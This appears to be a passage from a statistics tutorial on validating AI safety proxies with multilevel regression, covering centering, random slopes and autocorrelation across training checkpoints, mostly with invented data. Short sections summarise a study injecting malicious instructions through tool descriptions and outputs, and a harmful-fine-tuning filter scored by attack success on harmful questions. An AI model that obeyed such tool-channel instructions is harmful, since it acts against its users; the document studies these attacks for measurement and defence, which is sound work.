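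*Grand-mean centering* subtracts the average of the whole data set from every score. In the example the average is 5, so model A's scores become −4, −3 and −2. Every score shifts by the same amount, so the slope stays at 1.7 in the pooled regression and −0.91 with a random intercept. Only the intercept changes, becoming the expected risk at an average proxy score. Enders and Tofighi recommend this centering when the question is about a group-level variable and the individual score is only a control, for example when an analyst wants the effect of model size on risk after adjusting for the proxy. Grand-mean centering separates the within-model and between-model slopes only if the model average is also in the regression, which gives Mundlak's form with a shifted intercept.

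Per-model z-scores cause a different problem. Subtracting the model's average is fine, but dividing by the model's own standard deviation changes the unit from model to model. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 1 point in one model and 10 points in another, and risk falls by one percentage point per proxy point in both. The slopes on z-scores are then −1 and −10 percentage points per standard deviation. The standard deviation also depends on how long training ran, so extending a run would change the model's slope even if the relation between proxy and risk stayed the same.

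If the analyst converts the risk to z-scores too, each model's slope becomes the correlation between proxy and risk within that model. Models A and B would both have a slope of −1, although risk changes twice as fast per proxy point in A. Model C would have no z-scores for risk, because the standard deviation of its risk is zero.

An activation measure may have a different natural scale in each network, so that raw units aren't comparable across networks. Z-scores are often used to address this, but it is better to divide by a quantity that does not depend on the run, such as the spread of the measure over a fixed set of prompts in the starting network. Dividing every model's scores by one common number is harmless.

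### Three levels

With several runs per model, the departure from the model average still mixes two relations, and the same step separates them. For checkpoint $t$ of run $r$ of model $m$,

$$x_{mrt} = \bar x_m + (\bar x_{mr} - \bar x_m) + (x_{mrt} - \bar x_{mr}).$$

The three terms are the model mean, the run mean minus the model mean, and the checkpoint minus the run mean. Each has its own slope:

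$$y_{mrt} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{model}}\,\bar x_m + \beta_{\text{run}}(\bar x_{mr}-\bar x_m) + \beta_{\text{ckpt}}(x_{mrt}-\bar x_{mr}) + u_m + r_{mr} + e_{mrt}.$$

In the earlier table of twelve rows, these slopes were 0, +1 and −0.5. The first row, from model A, has a proxy score of 26 and a risk of 9%. Model A's average proxy score is 20 and this run's average is 24, so the score splits into 20 + 4 + 2. The average risk is 6% in both models, which makes the intercept 6. The regression gives 6 + 0 × 20 + 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 9, which equals the observed risk.

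In lme4, with the three parts as columns of the table and a unique label for every run, the formula is

`risk ~ model_mean + run_dev + ckpt_dev + (1 | model) + (1 | run)`

Researchers who study daily life already work this way. *Covariation of psychobiological stress regulation with valence and quantity of social interactions* has repeated measurements nested in days and days in participants. It splits each measure of social contact into the value at that moment minus the day's mean, the day's mean minus the person's mean, and the person's mean minus the average of all persons' means. *Centering Predictor Variables in Three-Level Contextual Models* (Brincks, Enders and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the choice of centering depends closely on the hypothesis when there are more than two levels. For monitoring during training, the hypothesis is about $\beta_{\text{ckpt}}$.

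### Starting checkpoints and the choice of saved checkpoints

Instead of the run's mean, one can subtract the score of the network the run started from. Chen, Arditi and colleagues' persona-vector shift is a score of this kind. Such a score is better suited to monitoring because the starting score is available on the first day of training, while the run's mean is unknown until the run ends.

As long as every model has a constant of its own in the regression, the two choices give the same within slope, since they differ only by a fixed amount per model. Without those constants, differences between models come back in, because

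$$x_{ij} - x_{0j} = (x_{ij} - \bar x_j) + (\bar x_j - x_{0j}),$$

and the last term is larger in models that moved further. Suppose model C had scored 7, 9 and 11 instead of 7, 8 and 9, with its risk still at 22%, and take each model's first checkpoint as its start. The within slope is now −0.5. A simple regression of risk on the change in proxy gives +0.86, because the model that moved furthest is also the most dangerous. Subtracting the starting risk as well only brings this to −0.21. A random intercept is not enough either, but adding each model's average change as a second predictor restores −0.5.

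Another weakness of starting scores is that any measurement error in a model's starting score enters all of its change scores, whereas a mean averages over several errors. The mean is still noisy, and that noise needs its own correction. Scoring the starting network several times with different prompts reduces the error in the starting score with little extra work.

A model's mean depends on which checkpoints someone saved. If the nine-point study had kept only the last checkpoint of A, the middle one of B and the first of C, the averages would be (3, 8), (5, 16) and (7, 22), and the between slope would be 3.5 instead of 2. With the first checkpoint of A, the middle one of B and the last of C, the slope would be 1.25. So the saved checkpoints should come from matching points in training for all models. If one run was saved much more often than the others, averaging the run means is safer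 than averaging all the checkpoints.

Since the proxy is easy to measure, there will often be checkpoints with a proxy score but no risk measurement. Bell and colleagues note that the extra scores can improve the group mean used for the between slope. For the within slope, they suggest subtracting the mean of only the observations that enter the regression, which guarantees that the slope uses only within-group variation. They add that the choice of mean usually makes a negligible difference, but it could matter here if the checkpoints chosen for risk measurement are unusual for their run.

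Bell and Jones (2014), in *Explaining Fixed Effects*, answer the objection that a mean over the whole period uses future scores to explain earlier outcomes. They treat the mean as an estimate of a general, unchanging characteristic of the individual. This is reasonable for a country's level of inequality but less so for a network in training, which may have no stable level. If it has none, the between slope describes averages over a particular stretch of training, and readers need to know which one.

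### Fixed effects or the within-between model

Economists usually estimate the within slope by fixed-effects regression, which gives each model its own constant. This is equivalent to subtracting each model's average from both proxy and risk and fitting a line through what remains. On the nine points it gives −1, the same as the within-between model. McNeish and Kelley (2019), in *Fixed Effects Models Versus Mixed Effects Models for Clustered Data*, say the choice of method depends largely on discipline, with psychology, medicine and education generally preferring models with random effects. Hamaker and Muthén, in *The Fixed Versus Random Effects Debate and How It Relates to Centering*, argue that the economists' dispute over fixed and random effects and the psychologists' dispute over centering are about the same issue.

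Fixed effects are hard to get wrong because nothing constant about a model can bias the slope, and the analyst does not have to assume that the models' intercepts follow a normal distribution, an assumption nobody can check with four models. A random-effects analysis is as safe only if the analyst separates the within-model and between-model slopes, and many do not. *On ignoring the random effects assumption in multilevel models* reviewed 204 articles from organizational science and applied psychology and found that only 106 dealt properly with the assumption that random effects are unrelated to the predictors.

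The same review calls centering mostly unnecessary. This is right in one sense, because the raw score gives the same within slope as the centered score if the model average is also included. But the average must then stay in the regression. In the nine-point data, the raw score and the model average have a correlation of 0.95, and if an analyst drops the average because the two look redundant, the slope again blends the within-model and between-model effects. In the within-between form, dropping the average does not change the within slope.

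Kelley and colleagues argued for the ordinary random-intercept regression over group-mean centering. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering*, a 2018 reply by Bell, Jones and Fairbrother, defends centering. For a safety proxy, the reply has the better argument, because the within-model and between-model slopes inform different decisions and a blended slope doesn't help with either.

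Bell and Jones see few if any occasions for preferring fixed effects, mainly because the within-between model gives the same within slope and also estimates the between slope. They quote Mundlak's remark that "there is only one estimator". Their simulations support this view, but they used 30 or 100 higher-level units, many more than most studies of AI models can include.

They also describe what fixed effects discard, using a study of whether democracy makes peace between countries more likely. The fixed-effects estimate showed no relation, but most countries never change their political system or go from peace to war, and the method effectively removes them from the sample. A model whose proxy score hardly changes during training would similarly add almost nothing to a fixed-effects analysis, even though its average score is useful evidence on whether the proxy ranks models correctly.

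However, the between slope from the within-between model does not control for anything unobserved. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics courses, gives the same warning about the contextual effect.

Bell and colleagues later listed three reasons for choosing fixed effects: the researcher isn't interested in the higher level, slopes don't vary between groups, or there are too few groups to estimate how much they vary. The third reason will often apply to safety proxies. With three or four models and a question only about monitoring, fixed effects are a sound choice. If the study is also meant to help choose between the models, or the analyst wants to estimate how much the slope varies, the within-between model is better.

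The two methods no longer agree exactly when the risk is measured as a count of misaligned answers and analyzed with logistic regression, which models the odds of misalignment. The within slope from the within-between model can then be slightly biased, though Bell and colleagues cite simulations in which severe bias was hard to find. They suggest using both methods and comparing the results.

### Testing whether the two slopes are equal

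If the within and between slopes were truly equal, a single slope would be legitimate and more precise, because it would use all the variation in the proxy. A *Wald test* checks this by dividing the difference between the two estimates by its standard error. As the two parts of the proxy are uncorrelated, that is approximately

$$z = \frac{\hat\beta_B - \hat\beta_W}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_B^2 + \text{SE}_W^2}}.$$

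In Enders and Tofighi's data, the slopes were −0.608 and −0.294, with standard errors of 0.040 and 0.013, so $z$ is about −7.5 (they report −7.39 from the exact calculation). By convention, a $z$ above 2 or below −2 is evidence that the slopes differ. In Mundlak's form, the same test is whether $\beta_C$ differs from zero.

The *Hausman test* compares the fixed-effects slope with the slope from a random-intercept model that uses the raw score. Bell and Jones argue that it only tests whether the within and between slopes are alike, although textbooks often present it as the way to choose between fixed and random effects. They add that a regression with both slopes makes this choice unnecessary. They cite a textbook study of schooling and wages in which the test led to the choice of fixed effects, although schooling never changed within a person and a fixed-effects model therefore could not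 estimate its effect.

The test is unreliable with only three models, and neither of its results for the nine points can be trusted. The Hausman statistic, computed with the variances from lme4's random-intercept fit, is about 2.0 (p = 0.15), so it does not clearly distinguish slopes of +2 and −1. That fit treats the steady rise in risk from A to C as random scatter, which makes the between slope look very uncertain. The Wald test from the within-between model gives a $z$ of 8.5, but only because the three invented averages lie exactly on a line.

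According to *Hierarchical Linear Models*, a contextual effect may be an artefact of a poorly measured individual score, because the group average then carries part of that score's effect. A noisy proxy could therefore show a significant difference between its within-model and between-model slopes even if the true slopes were equal.

When there are few models, failing to find a difference between the slopes is weak evidence that they are equal. If the between slope has a standard error of 1.5, only a difference of about 3 or more would reach significance. Reporting the difference with its confidence interval is more informative, because readers can see whether the interval includes differences large enough to change a decision. Bell and colleagues allow that a small bias may be worth accepting for a more precise estimate, but an analyst validating an alarm has little reason to accept that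 bias.

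## Letting each model have its own slope

The within-model slope of −1 in the nine-point example is the average of three different slopes: −2 in model A, −1 in model B and 0 in model C. The within-between regression gives one slope for all three, so someone using it to monitor model C would rely on a proxy that doesn't track that model's risk. The standard error is also usually too small, because the regression assumes that all models share one slope. A regression with a random slope lets the slope differ from model to model and estimates how much it varies.

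### The equation and its code

For checkpoint $i$ of model $j$, the within-between regression gains one term:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_B\,\bar x_j + \beta_W\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_j) + u_{0j} + u_{1j}\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_j) + e_{ij}.$$

The random intercept, $u_{0j}$, is the old $u_j$ with a new label. The new term $u_{1j}$ is how far model $j$'s slope lies from the average slope $\beta_W$, so the model's own slope is $\beta_W + u_{1j}$. The two random effects come from a joint normal distribution,

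$$\begin{pmatrix} u_{0j} \\ u_{1j} \end{pmatrix} \sim N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_0^2 & \sigma_{01} \\ \sigma_{01} & \tau^2 \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the spread of the models' risk levels around what their average proxy scores predict, and $\tau$, the slope spread, is the standard deviation of the true slopes across models. The covariance $\sigma_{01}$ is positive if models with unusually high risk also tend to have high slopes.

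Bell and colleagues describe a positive covariance as lines "fanning out" from the point where the predictor is zero, and a negative one as lines fanning in. With a centered proxy, zero is each model's own average. At a distance $d$ from that average, the variance across the models' lines is $\sigma_0^2 + 2d\,\sigma_{01} + d^2\tau^2$. Suppose $\sigma_0$ is 3 percentage points, $\tau$ is 0.37 and the correlation between intercepts and slopes is 0.5. The standard deviation of risk across models is then 4.2 points when every model's proxy is 5 above its average, and 2.6 points when every model's proxy is 5 below. This pattern is plausible for safety data, since a model that almost never misbehaves has little room for its risk to change.

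The covariance between intercepts and slopes depends on where the predictor $d$ equals zero, so fixing the covariance at zero is a stronger assumption than it looks. *AI Cartography* regresses benchmark scores on the base-10 logarithm of model size in billions of parameters, with slopes that vary over several groupings, and fixes the correlations between intercepts and slopes at zero. Here $d = 0$ means a model with one billion parameters, so fixing the correlations forces the groups' lines to lie closest together at that size. When the researchers estimated the correlations instead, the fit became singular, meaning that an estimate landed on the edge of its possible range.

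The random slope should multiply the centered score. Mundlak's form, which uses the raw score, is equivalent to the within-between form only when the regression has no random slopes. A random slope on the raw score adds the term $u_{1j}x_{ij} = u_{1j}(x_{ij}-\bar x_j) + u_{1j}\,\bar x_j$, whose second part makes the spread of the intercepts depend on the models' average scores.

For checkpoints in runs in models, the lme4 formula is

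`risk ~ model_mean + run_dev + ckpt_dev + (1 + ckpt_dev | model) + (1 | run)`

The term `(1 + ckpt_dev | model)` gives each model its own intercept and its own slope for changes during a run, and estimates their covariance. The double bar in `(1 + ckpt_dev || model)` sets the covariance to zero. The R package brms accepts the same formula but uses Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution for every unknown, including $\tau$. The between-model slope cannot vary by model, because each model has only one average.

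### Why more checkpoints do not replicate the average slope

If slopes differ between models, a hundred more checkpoints of model A will pin down A's slope and reveal almost nothing about the slope of any other model. For $J$ models with equally informative checkpoints, the variance of the estimated average slope is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_W) = \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{J\,S},$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared departures of the proxy from its average within one model. More checkpoints raise $S$ and shrink the second term, while only more models shrink the first. A regression with random intercepts alone leaves out the first term, because its intercepts deal with the shared *level* of a model's checkpoints and do nothing about their shared slope.

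Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2009), in *Conclusions beyond support*, measured the damage by simulation. Their motivating example was the size of birds' eggs, which may rise or fall with laying order. Each simulated data set had 30 individuals, 15 in each of two treatments, with five sequential measurements per individual. They drew the individual slopes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so any significant result was a false positive. They varied the spread of the slopes and the scatter around each individual's line, and generated 1,000 data sets for every combination.

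A 5% test should give false positives 5% of the time. With random intercepts only, the test of the average slope had a false positive rate that averaged 23% in one panel of results and 9.5% in the other, which used a different number of measurements per individual. These rates rose with the spread of the slopes and fell as the scatter around individual lines increased. With random slopes, the rate was about 5% in both panels. The estimate of the average slope was unbiased with or without random slopes.

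They repeated the exercise with real eggs from 30 pairs of zebra finches, which they assigned at random to two fictional treatments. The treatments could not affect how eggs changed over the laying sequence, yet random-intercept models gave a significant difference in slope between them in 8.5% to 41% of repetitions, depending on the clutch and on whether the outcome was egg size or yolk colour. With random slopes, the range fell to 4.5% to 6.1%. Schielzeth and Forstmeier also surveyed studies of maternal effects in birds. Only two of the 18 that used mixed models explicitly dealt with the problem.

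Bell and colleagues ran a matching simulation with 60 groups of 10 observations or 30 groups of 20. They tested 32 set-ups, varying the distribution of the intercepts, the type of outcome and whether slopes differed between groups. When slopes differed and the fitted model ignored it, standard errors understated how much the estimates varied. This also happened with fixed-effects regression, even with robust standard errors, so giving each model its own constant does not fix the problem. When slopes did not differ, all the methods performed alike, so the unneeded random slopes did no visible harm, though most proxy studies have far fewer than 30 groups.

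They also give two published examples from research on countries. In one, which relates democracy to import tariffs, random slopes changed the estimate from −0.227 to −0.143 and its standard error from 0.086 to 0.187. A single country, Bangladesh, was driving the relation. In the other, on public debt and economic growth, the estimate stayed at −0.021 but the standard error tripled from 0.003 to 0.009.

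### Five models worked through

In another invented example, an analyst fits a separate within-model line to each of five models. The slopes, in percentage points of misaligned answers per point of proxy, are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, each with a standard error of 0.15. The analyst then treats the five slopes as data. This *two-stage* analysis is simple enough to do on paper, and it gives nearly the same answer as the full regression when the models contribute similar amounts of data.

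The average slope is 0.40. If all five models shared one true slope, the standard error of the average would be 0.15/√5 = 0.067, and the 95% interval would run from 0.27 to 0.53. An analyst who assumed this would report a clearly positive slope.

The five slopes are much too far apart for that assumption. Their squared distances from 0.40 add up to 0.64, so their variance is 0.64/4 = 0.16. Measurement error accounts for only 0.15² = 0.0225 of it. The rest estimates the variance of the true slopes:

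$$\hat\tau^2 = 0.16 - 0.0225 = 0.1375, \qquad \hat\tau \approx 0.37.$$

The standard error of the average is now $\sqrt{0.16/5} = 0.179$. With five slopes, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.90. The same data no longer exclude an average slope of zero. (The slope of a new model is more uncertain still, and needs a prediction interval.)

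Quadrupling the number of checkpoints per model, over the same range of the proxy, would halve the standard error of each model's slope. The standard error calculated by assuming a common slope would also halve, from 0.067 to 0.034, but the one calculated by allowing slopes to differ would fall only from 0.179 to 0.169. Using ten models, each with the original number of checkpoints, would reduce the latter to about 0.126.

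A random-intercept regression on the raw checkpoints would understate the standard error slightly less than the common-slope calculation does, because the slope differences it cannot fit end up in its residuals. With ten checkpoints per model, its standard error would be around 0.084, still less than half of 0.179.

The narrow interval is for the average slope of *these five models*, and it is the right one to use if nobody will apply the proxy to another model. The wide interval is for the average slope over the population from which the five came. Anyone who cites a validation study in support of a proxy for future models is relying on the population average, but the usual interval from a fixed-effects regression is only for the average of the models studied.

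### Partial pooling

Someone who has to monitor one of the five models wants that model's slope, and there are two obvious estimates. The model's own slope is unbiased but noisy, and the average over models is more stable but may be wrong for this model. Partial pooling combines them:

$$\tilde b_j = \lambda_j\,b_j + (1-\lambda_j)\,\bar b, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_j^2}.$$

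Here $b_j$ is the model's own slope and $\bar b$ the average. In the example, $\lambda_j$ is 0.1375/0.16 = 0.86 for every model.

| Model | Own slope | Partially pooled slope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| E | −0.1 | −0.03 |

Pooling moves the slopes only a little, because they differ from each other by much more than their standard errors. Model E's slope goes from −0.1 to about −0.03, and the proxy still looks useless for monitoring E, whatever the average slope is. If E had only one short run and a standard error of 0.6, $\lambda_j$ would be about 0.28, and pooling would change the same slope of −0.1 to +0.26. That positive value would come almost entirely from the other four models. Analysts should therefore report each model's own slope and standard error beside its pooled slope, particularly when pooling has changed the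 sign.

Random slopes also change the average slope when some models are more informative than others. A common-slope regression weights each model by $1/\text{SE}_j^2$, so a model with a standard error of 0.05 counts nine times as much as one with 0.15. With random slopes the weights are $1/(\tau^2 + \text{SE}_j^2)$, and for $\tau = 0.37$ the ratio drops to 1.14. The estimate can therefore change when one adds a random slope, as in the tariff study. A large change is a sign that one or two models, perhaps those whose proxy moved furthest in training, had dominated the common slope.

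### Comparing the slope spread with the average slope

A slope spread of 0.37 is large beside an average of 0.40 and would be negligible beside an average of 5. *AI Cartography* turns this comparison into a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR}_\beta = \frac{\beta^2}{\sum_S \sigma_{S,1}^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the average slope and the sum adds up the slope variances from every grouping in the regression. Dividing $\beta^2$ by $\beta^2$ plus the same sum gives a version between 0 and 1, which the paper calls the reliability of the slope. (It measures consistency over groups and has nothing to do with measurement noise in a score.)

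For more than 4,000 submissions to a public leaderboard, the slope of benchmark score on model size had a ratio of 1.12 and a reliability of 0.53. The paper concludes that an average scaling law would be misleading. The five invented slopes give almost the same ratio, 0.40²/0.1375 = 1.16, and almost the same reliability, 0.54.

The source of the variation matters as much as the ratio. In the leaderboard data, about 30% of the slope variance came from the benchmark, 17% from the contributor who submitted the model and 13% from the architecture, with most of the remainder in combinations of these. The benchmark share arises because scores rise faster with model size on some benchmarks than on others, which isn't a problem for someone who uses only one benchmark. For a safety proxy, the variance across models is usually the right one for the ratio's denominator.

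The paper also reports a slope reliability of 0.97 for a general ability that it infers from the individual test questions. The two figures measure stability over different things, and the paper says they are not directly exchangeable, so the 0.97 does not prove that better measurement makes slopes consistent.

Unless the analyst has made an activation proxy comparable across networks, differences in its units will also inflate the spread of the slopes. Schielzeth and Forstmeier recommend that every study standardize the predictor and outcome, then report the standard deviation of the slopes. For proxies, this standardization should not use z-scores computed within each model.

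Individual models can have real slopes even when the average slope is near zero. *DEPART*, the study of seven models in 54 languages, includes a predictor called fertility, the average number of tokens (word pieces) a model's tokenizer produces per word. On reasoning tasks, the interval for fertility's average slope just included zero. But the slopes of individual models had a standard deviation of 0.058, or about six accuracy points for each standard deviation of fertility. This variation accounted for 12.1% of the variance in scores, compared with 1.4% on language-understanding tasks. *DEPART* argues that an analysis with a single slope would have wrongly dismissed fertility as irrelevant.

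The paper's data are good evidence that fertility matters more in some of the seven models than in others, but much poorer evidence of how much it matters in any particular one. The paper acknowledges that the prior shrinks the per-model slopes aggressively because there are so few models.

### An interval that did not widen

Adding random slopes usually widens the interval for an average slope when the slopes really differ, but one recent safety study shows no such widening. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) gave ten models the same malicious instructions, either in the user's message or through a tool's description or output. They tested whether "agent-native" models, whose developers advertise training for tool use, discount instructions from tools less than general-purpose models do. The predictor is the channel, either user message or tool, and a model's slope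 is the change in the attack's success from one channel to the other.

Their logistic regression with random intercepts estimated the difference between the two kinds of model at 1.71 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), with a 95% interval from 1.58 to 1.84. With a random slope for each model, the estimate fell to 1.45, with an interval from 1.32 to 1.58. Both intervals are 0.26 wide, but with five models on each side, the second should be much wider than the first if the models' slopes differ. The zebra finch example also compared slopes between two groups of individuals, and leaving out random slopes there produced many false positives.

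The slopes do differ between models, according to the success counts that Syed and Yasaei publish. The change in log-odds from the user's message to the tool ranges from −1.98 to +0.43 among the agent-native models, and from −2.09 to −1.32 among the others. A two-stage comparison of the groups' average changes gives a difference of 1.09, with a standard error of 0.46 and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 2.2. This calculation ignores differences between attack cases, so its estimate is on a somewhat smaller scale than the regression's. But its standard error is 42% of its estimate, while the published interval implies a standard error of less than 5% of the regression's estimate.

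The published intervals look too narrow even if every model had the same slope. Sampling error alone in the roughly 5,900 outcomes would give a standard error of about 0.11 on the rough scale, but the intervals imply 0.07. The paper doesn't say what software or method produced them. Some fast approximations to Bayesian fitting are known to understate uncertainty and could explain the narrow intervals, but this is a guess.

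Syed and Yasaei write that partial pooling makes their estimate meaningful with only ten models, whereas a simple test of group means would not be meaningful. Partial pooling can improve the estimates for individual models, but it can't supply information about untested models. Elsewhere, they more carefully treat the size of the gap as an estimate for their ten models rather than a constant for all models. The counts support the direction of the difference, but not the stated precision.

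### Slopes that vary by run and by dataset

If each of the five invented models had only one run, $\tau = 0.37$ would mix two kinds of variation. The proxy may track risk differently in different models, or it may track risk differently from run to run of the same model, because the dataset, learning rate or seed changed. One run per model cannot separate these, just as it could not separate the intercepts. With several runs per model, the formula can include both:

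`risk ~ model_mean + run_dev + ckpt_dev + (1 + run_dev + ckpt_dev | model) + (1 + ckpt_dev | run)`

The last term gives each run its own slope over its checkpoints. The term for models now also lets the between-run slope differ from model to model. This calls for at least three runs per model, and preferably more, because a line through two run averages fits perfectly and leaves no way to judge its error.

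Whether to add runs of the same models depends on how much of the variation in slopes is between models and how much is between runs. Suppose the analyst does four runs of each of the five models, each as informative as the original. If the slopes vary only between models, the standard error of the average slope falls from 0.179 to 0.169, which is hardly worth the computing time. If they vary only between runs, the analyst has 20 independent slopes instead of five, and the standard error falls to 0.089.

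Leaving out the run slopes causes the same error one level down. The regression treats the checkpoints of a run as independent evidence about the model's slope, and some of the variation between runs can show up as variation between models. The slope may also need to vary by dataset. Suppose the proxy tracks risk during training on bad medical advice but not during training on maths problems. Every model trained on the medical data then shares that slope, and the term `(1 + ckpt_dev | dataset)` belongs in the formula if the study has enough datasets to estimate it.

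### How many slopes to include

The formula with slopes for models and runs already has nine variances and covariances besides the residual, which is a lot to estimate from five models. Psycholinguists have argued for years about how many random slopes to include. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommended testing hypotheses with the maximal structure, which includes every random slope that the design justifies. Their simulations showed that random intercepts alone make false positives far too common. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models*, replied that the maximal structure reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect, when the true slope variation is small. They preferred a simpler structure that the data support, chosen by comparing the fit of candidate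 structures.

In the five-model example, allowing the slopes to differ when they are truly identical would typically widen the interval from ±0.13 to ±0.19. If the slopes differ as much as they do in the example, assuming a common slope gives an interval of ±0.13 when it should be ±0.50.

Using the data to decide whether to include a random slope is risky with so few models. If the true slope spread is 0.15, the same as each slope's standard error, a standard test for differences between five slopes would detect them in only about 31% of studies. In the others, the analyst would drop the random slope, yet a common-slope test applied to data like these has a false-positive rate of about 17% instead of 5%. Matuschek and colleagues were writing about experiments with dozens of participants, where a comparison of fits can draw on much more data.

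For a safety proxy, it makes sense to follow Barr and colleagues on the slope of interest and Matuschek and colleagues on everything else. The slope whose average will appear in the conclusion should always vary by model, even if a test finds no significant variation. If the fit fails, the analyst can first drop the covariances, then the varying slopes of control variables. Schielzeth and Forstmeier also suggest fitting smaller preliminary regressions to see which slopes vary enough to matter.

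In *DEPART*, only fertility has a separate slope for each model. The strongest predictor, the similarity between a model's internal activations for a language and its activations for English, has one slope shared by all seven models. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity went with 6.5 more accuracy points on understanding tasks (90% interval 5.1 to 7.9) and 9.4 more on reasoning tasks. *DEPART* recommends the similarity as a proxy for multilingual ability, and it is the same kind of score as an activation-based safety proxy. Because the slope is shared, its interval may be too narrow for a claim about other models.

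The paper gives two reasons for leaving out the other slopes. First, the remaining predictors are properties of the language alone, so a separate slope for each model would imply that each model has its own typology. This does not apply to the similarity score, which differs between models. It is also doubtful for the other predictors, because a language's distance from English can hurt one model more than another even though the distance is the same for both. Second, additional slopes did not improve predictions for held-out languages. But those predictions were for the same seven models, so they are weak evidence about whether the slope would hold in an eighth. Holding out one model at a time would have been a more relevant check.

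## Checkpoints in time order: shared trends and autocorrelation

None of the regressions so far uses the order of the checkpoints, so shuffling the rows within each run would not change any slope or standard error. But each checkpoint is trained from the one before it, and ignoring the order causes two problems. First, proxy and risk may both drift during training, which produces a high correlation within a run whether or not they have any closer link, and can make the slope misleading. Second, neighbouring checkpoints tend to lie on the same side of the fitted line, so thirteen of them hold less information than thirteen independent measurements. This mainly makes the slope look more precise than it is, because the usual standard error is too small.

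### Correlation from drift alone

Here is an invented run with five evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 11 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 29 |
| Misaligned answers (%) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 18 |

The correlation between the proxy and the risk is 0.90, and the proxy's slope is 0.71. But each row is a straight line plus small fluctuations, and the fluctuations in the proxy are unrelated to those in the risk. If the regression includes training step as a second predictor, the proxy's slope is exactly zero. Centering doesn't help, because the drift happens within the run and subtracting the run's mean doesn't remove it.

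Two series can also seem related without any built-in trend. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent *random walks*, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Each walk was 50 values long, and they regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The relation was significant at the 5% level in 76 of the pairs. The slope divided by its standard error had an average size of 4.5, when about 0.8 is normal for unrelated data. With five unrelated walks as predictors, the test was significant 96% of the time.

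Each random walk wanders slowly, so over a limited stretch it tends to end well above or below where it started, and two such stretches are usually correlated, either positively or negatively. Weights in training accumulate small updates similarly, so both kinds of drift are plausible in a run.

Economists still argue about how much damage spurious regression does in practice. McCallum points out in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that such regressions usually have severely autocorrelated residuals, which a conscientious researcher would notice and correct for. In his simulations, the corrected tests rejected the null hypothesis at close to the proper rate. This is a fair answer for long economic series, but an analyst can rely less on the correction with only eight or thirteen checkpoints, because the autocorrelation is hard to detect and harder to estimate.

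### How many checkpoints a run is worth

The *lag-one autocorrelation* of a series is its correlation with itself one checkpoint earlier. If two unrelated series have lag-one autocorrelations $a$ and $b$, a run of $n$ checkpoints carries roughly as much information about their correlation as

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent checkpoints. The formula follows from a variance that Granger and Newbold quote from the statistician Maurice Kendall. For a regression slope, $a$ belongs to the centered proxy and $b$ to the residuals. Thirteen checkpoints with 0.8 in each series give 13 × 0.36/1.64 = 2.9, so they carry the information of about three, and the standard error should be about 2.1 times the usual one.

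| Run | Checkpoints | $a$ and $b$ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one series autocorrelated | 13 | 0.8 and 0 | 13 |
| Moderate autocorrelation | 13 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Strong autocorrelation | 13 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Same run, saved twice as often | 25 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 2.8 |
| Run twice as long | 25 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 5.5 |

Saving checkpoints twice as often in the same run adds almost no information, because neighbouring checkpoints are then more strongly correlated. If autocorrelation decays exponentially with the time between checkpoints, a correlation of 0.8 at one interval becomes 0.89 at half that interval. A longer run or a second run does add information.

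This is a large-sample formula, and it overstates the effect of autocorrelation in short runs. For series of length 20 with autocorrelations of 0.9, it implies an average squared correlation of 0.47, but the random walks in the simulation averaged only 0.26 despite being more strongly autocorrelated. Subtracting each run's mean removes some of the slow movement, and a rough calculation suggests that the 13 checkpoints are equivalent to nearer seven independent ones than three.

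Estimating the autocorrelations causes an error in the other direction. With 13 checkpoints, a true value of 0.8 typically comes out near 0.5, and the formula then gives an effective number of about eight. The two errors offset each other here only by luck, and a run this short is not enough to justify quoting an effective number to a decimal place.

A trend also distorts the estimate of autocorrelation. *Modeling qualitative between-person heterogeneity in time series* shows that data with a linear trend and no other dependence over time give a large positive autocorrelation if the analyst leaves the trend out of the model. The analyst should therefore plot both series and decide how to handle the trend before estimating the autocorrelation of what remains.

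Letting the slope vary by model gives some protection against autocorrelation. Suppose that accounting for autocorrelation raises the standard error of each slope in the five-model example from 0.15 to 0.32. The standard error of the average slope stays at 0.179, because it is calculated from the observed scatter of the five slopes. However, the estimated slope spread drops from 0.37 to 0.24, because more of the scatter is now attributed to error. Ignoring autocorrelation can therefore make error look like a real difference between models. Varying slopes don't protect against shared drift, because it pushes all five slopes the same way.

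### Two curves that move together

In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that removes harmful examples from fine-tuning data. They needed a score that takes little compute, so they used the network's *logit* (raw output) for starting its answer to a harmful request with "I", minus its logit for starting with "Sure". An answer that starts with "I" is usually a refusal, such as "I cannot", and one that starts with "Sure" usually complies, so a lower logit score means more danger. They measure risk by attack success, the percentage of 100 harmful questions that the model answers without a recognised refusal phrase.

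Hu and colleagues plotted the logit score and attack success against training step for three models. In every model, the logit score starts to fall when attack success starts to rise, and they conclude that the two are well correlated. They report no coefficient and no test that accounts for the trend. A coefficient would add little, because any curve that mostly falls has a strong negative correlation with any curve that mostly rises over the same steps. Each run also contains only one transition from refusing to complying, so even fifty checkpoints of it would count as one event.

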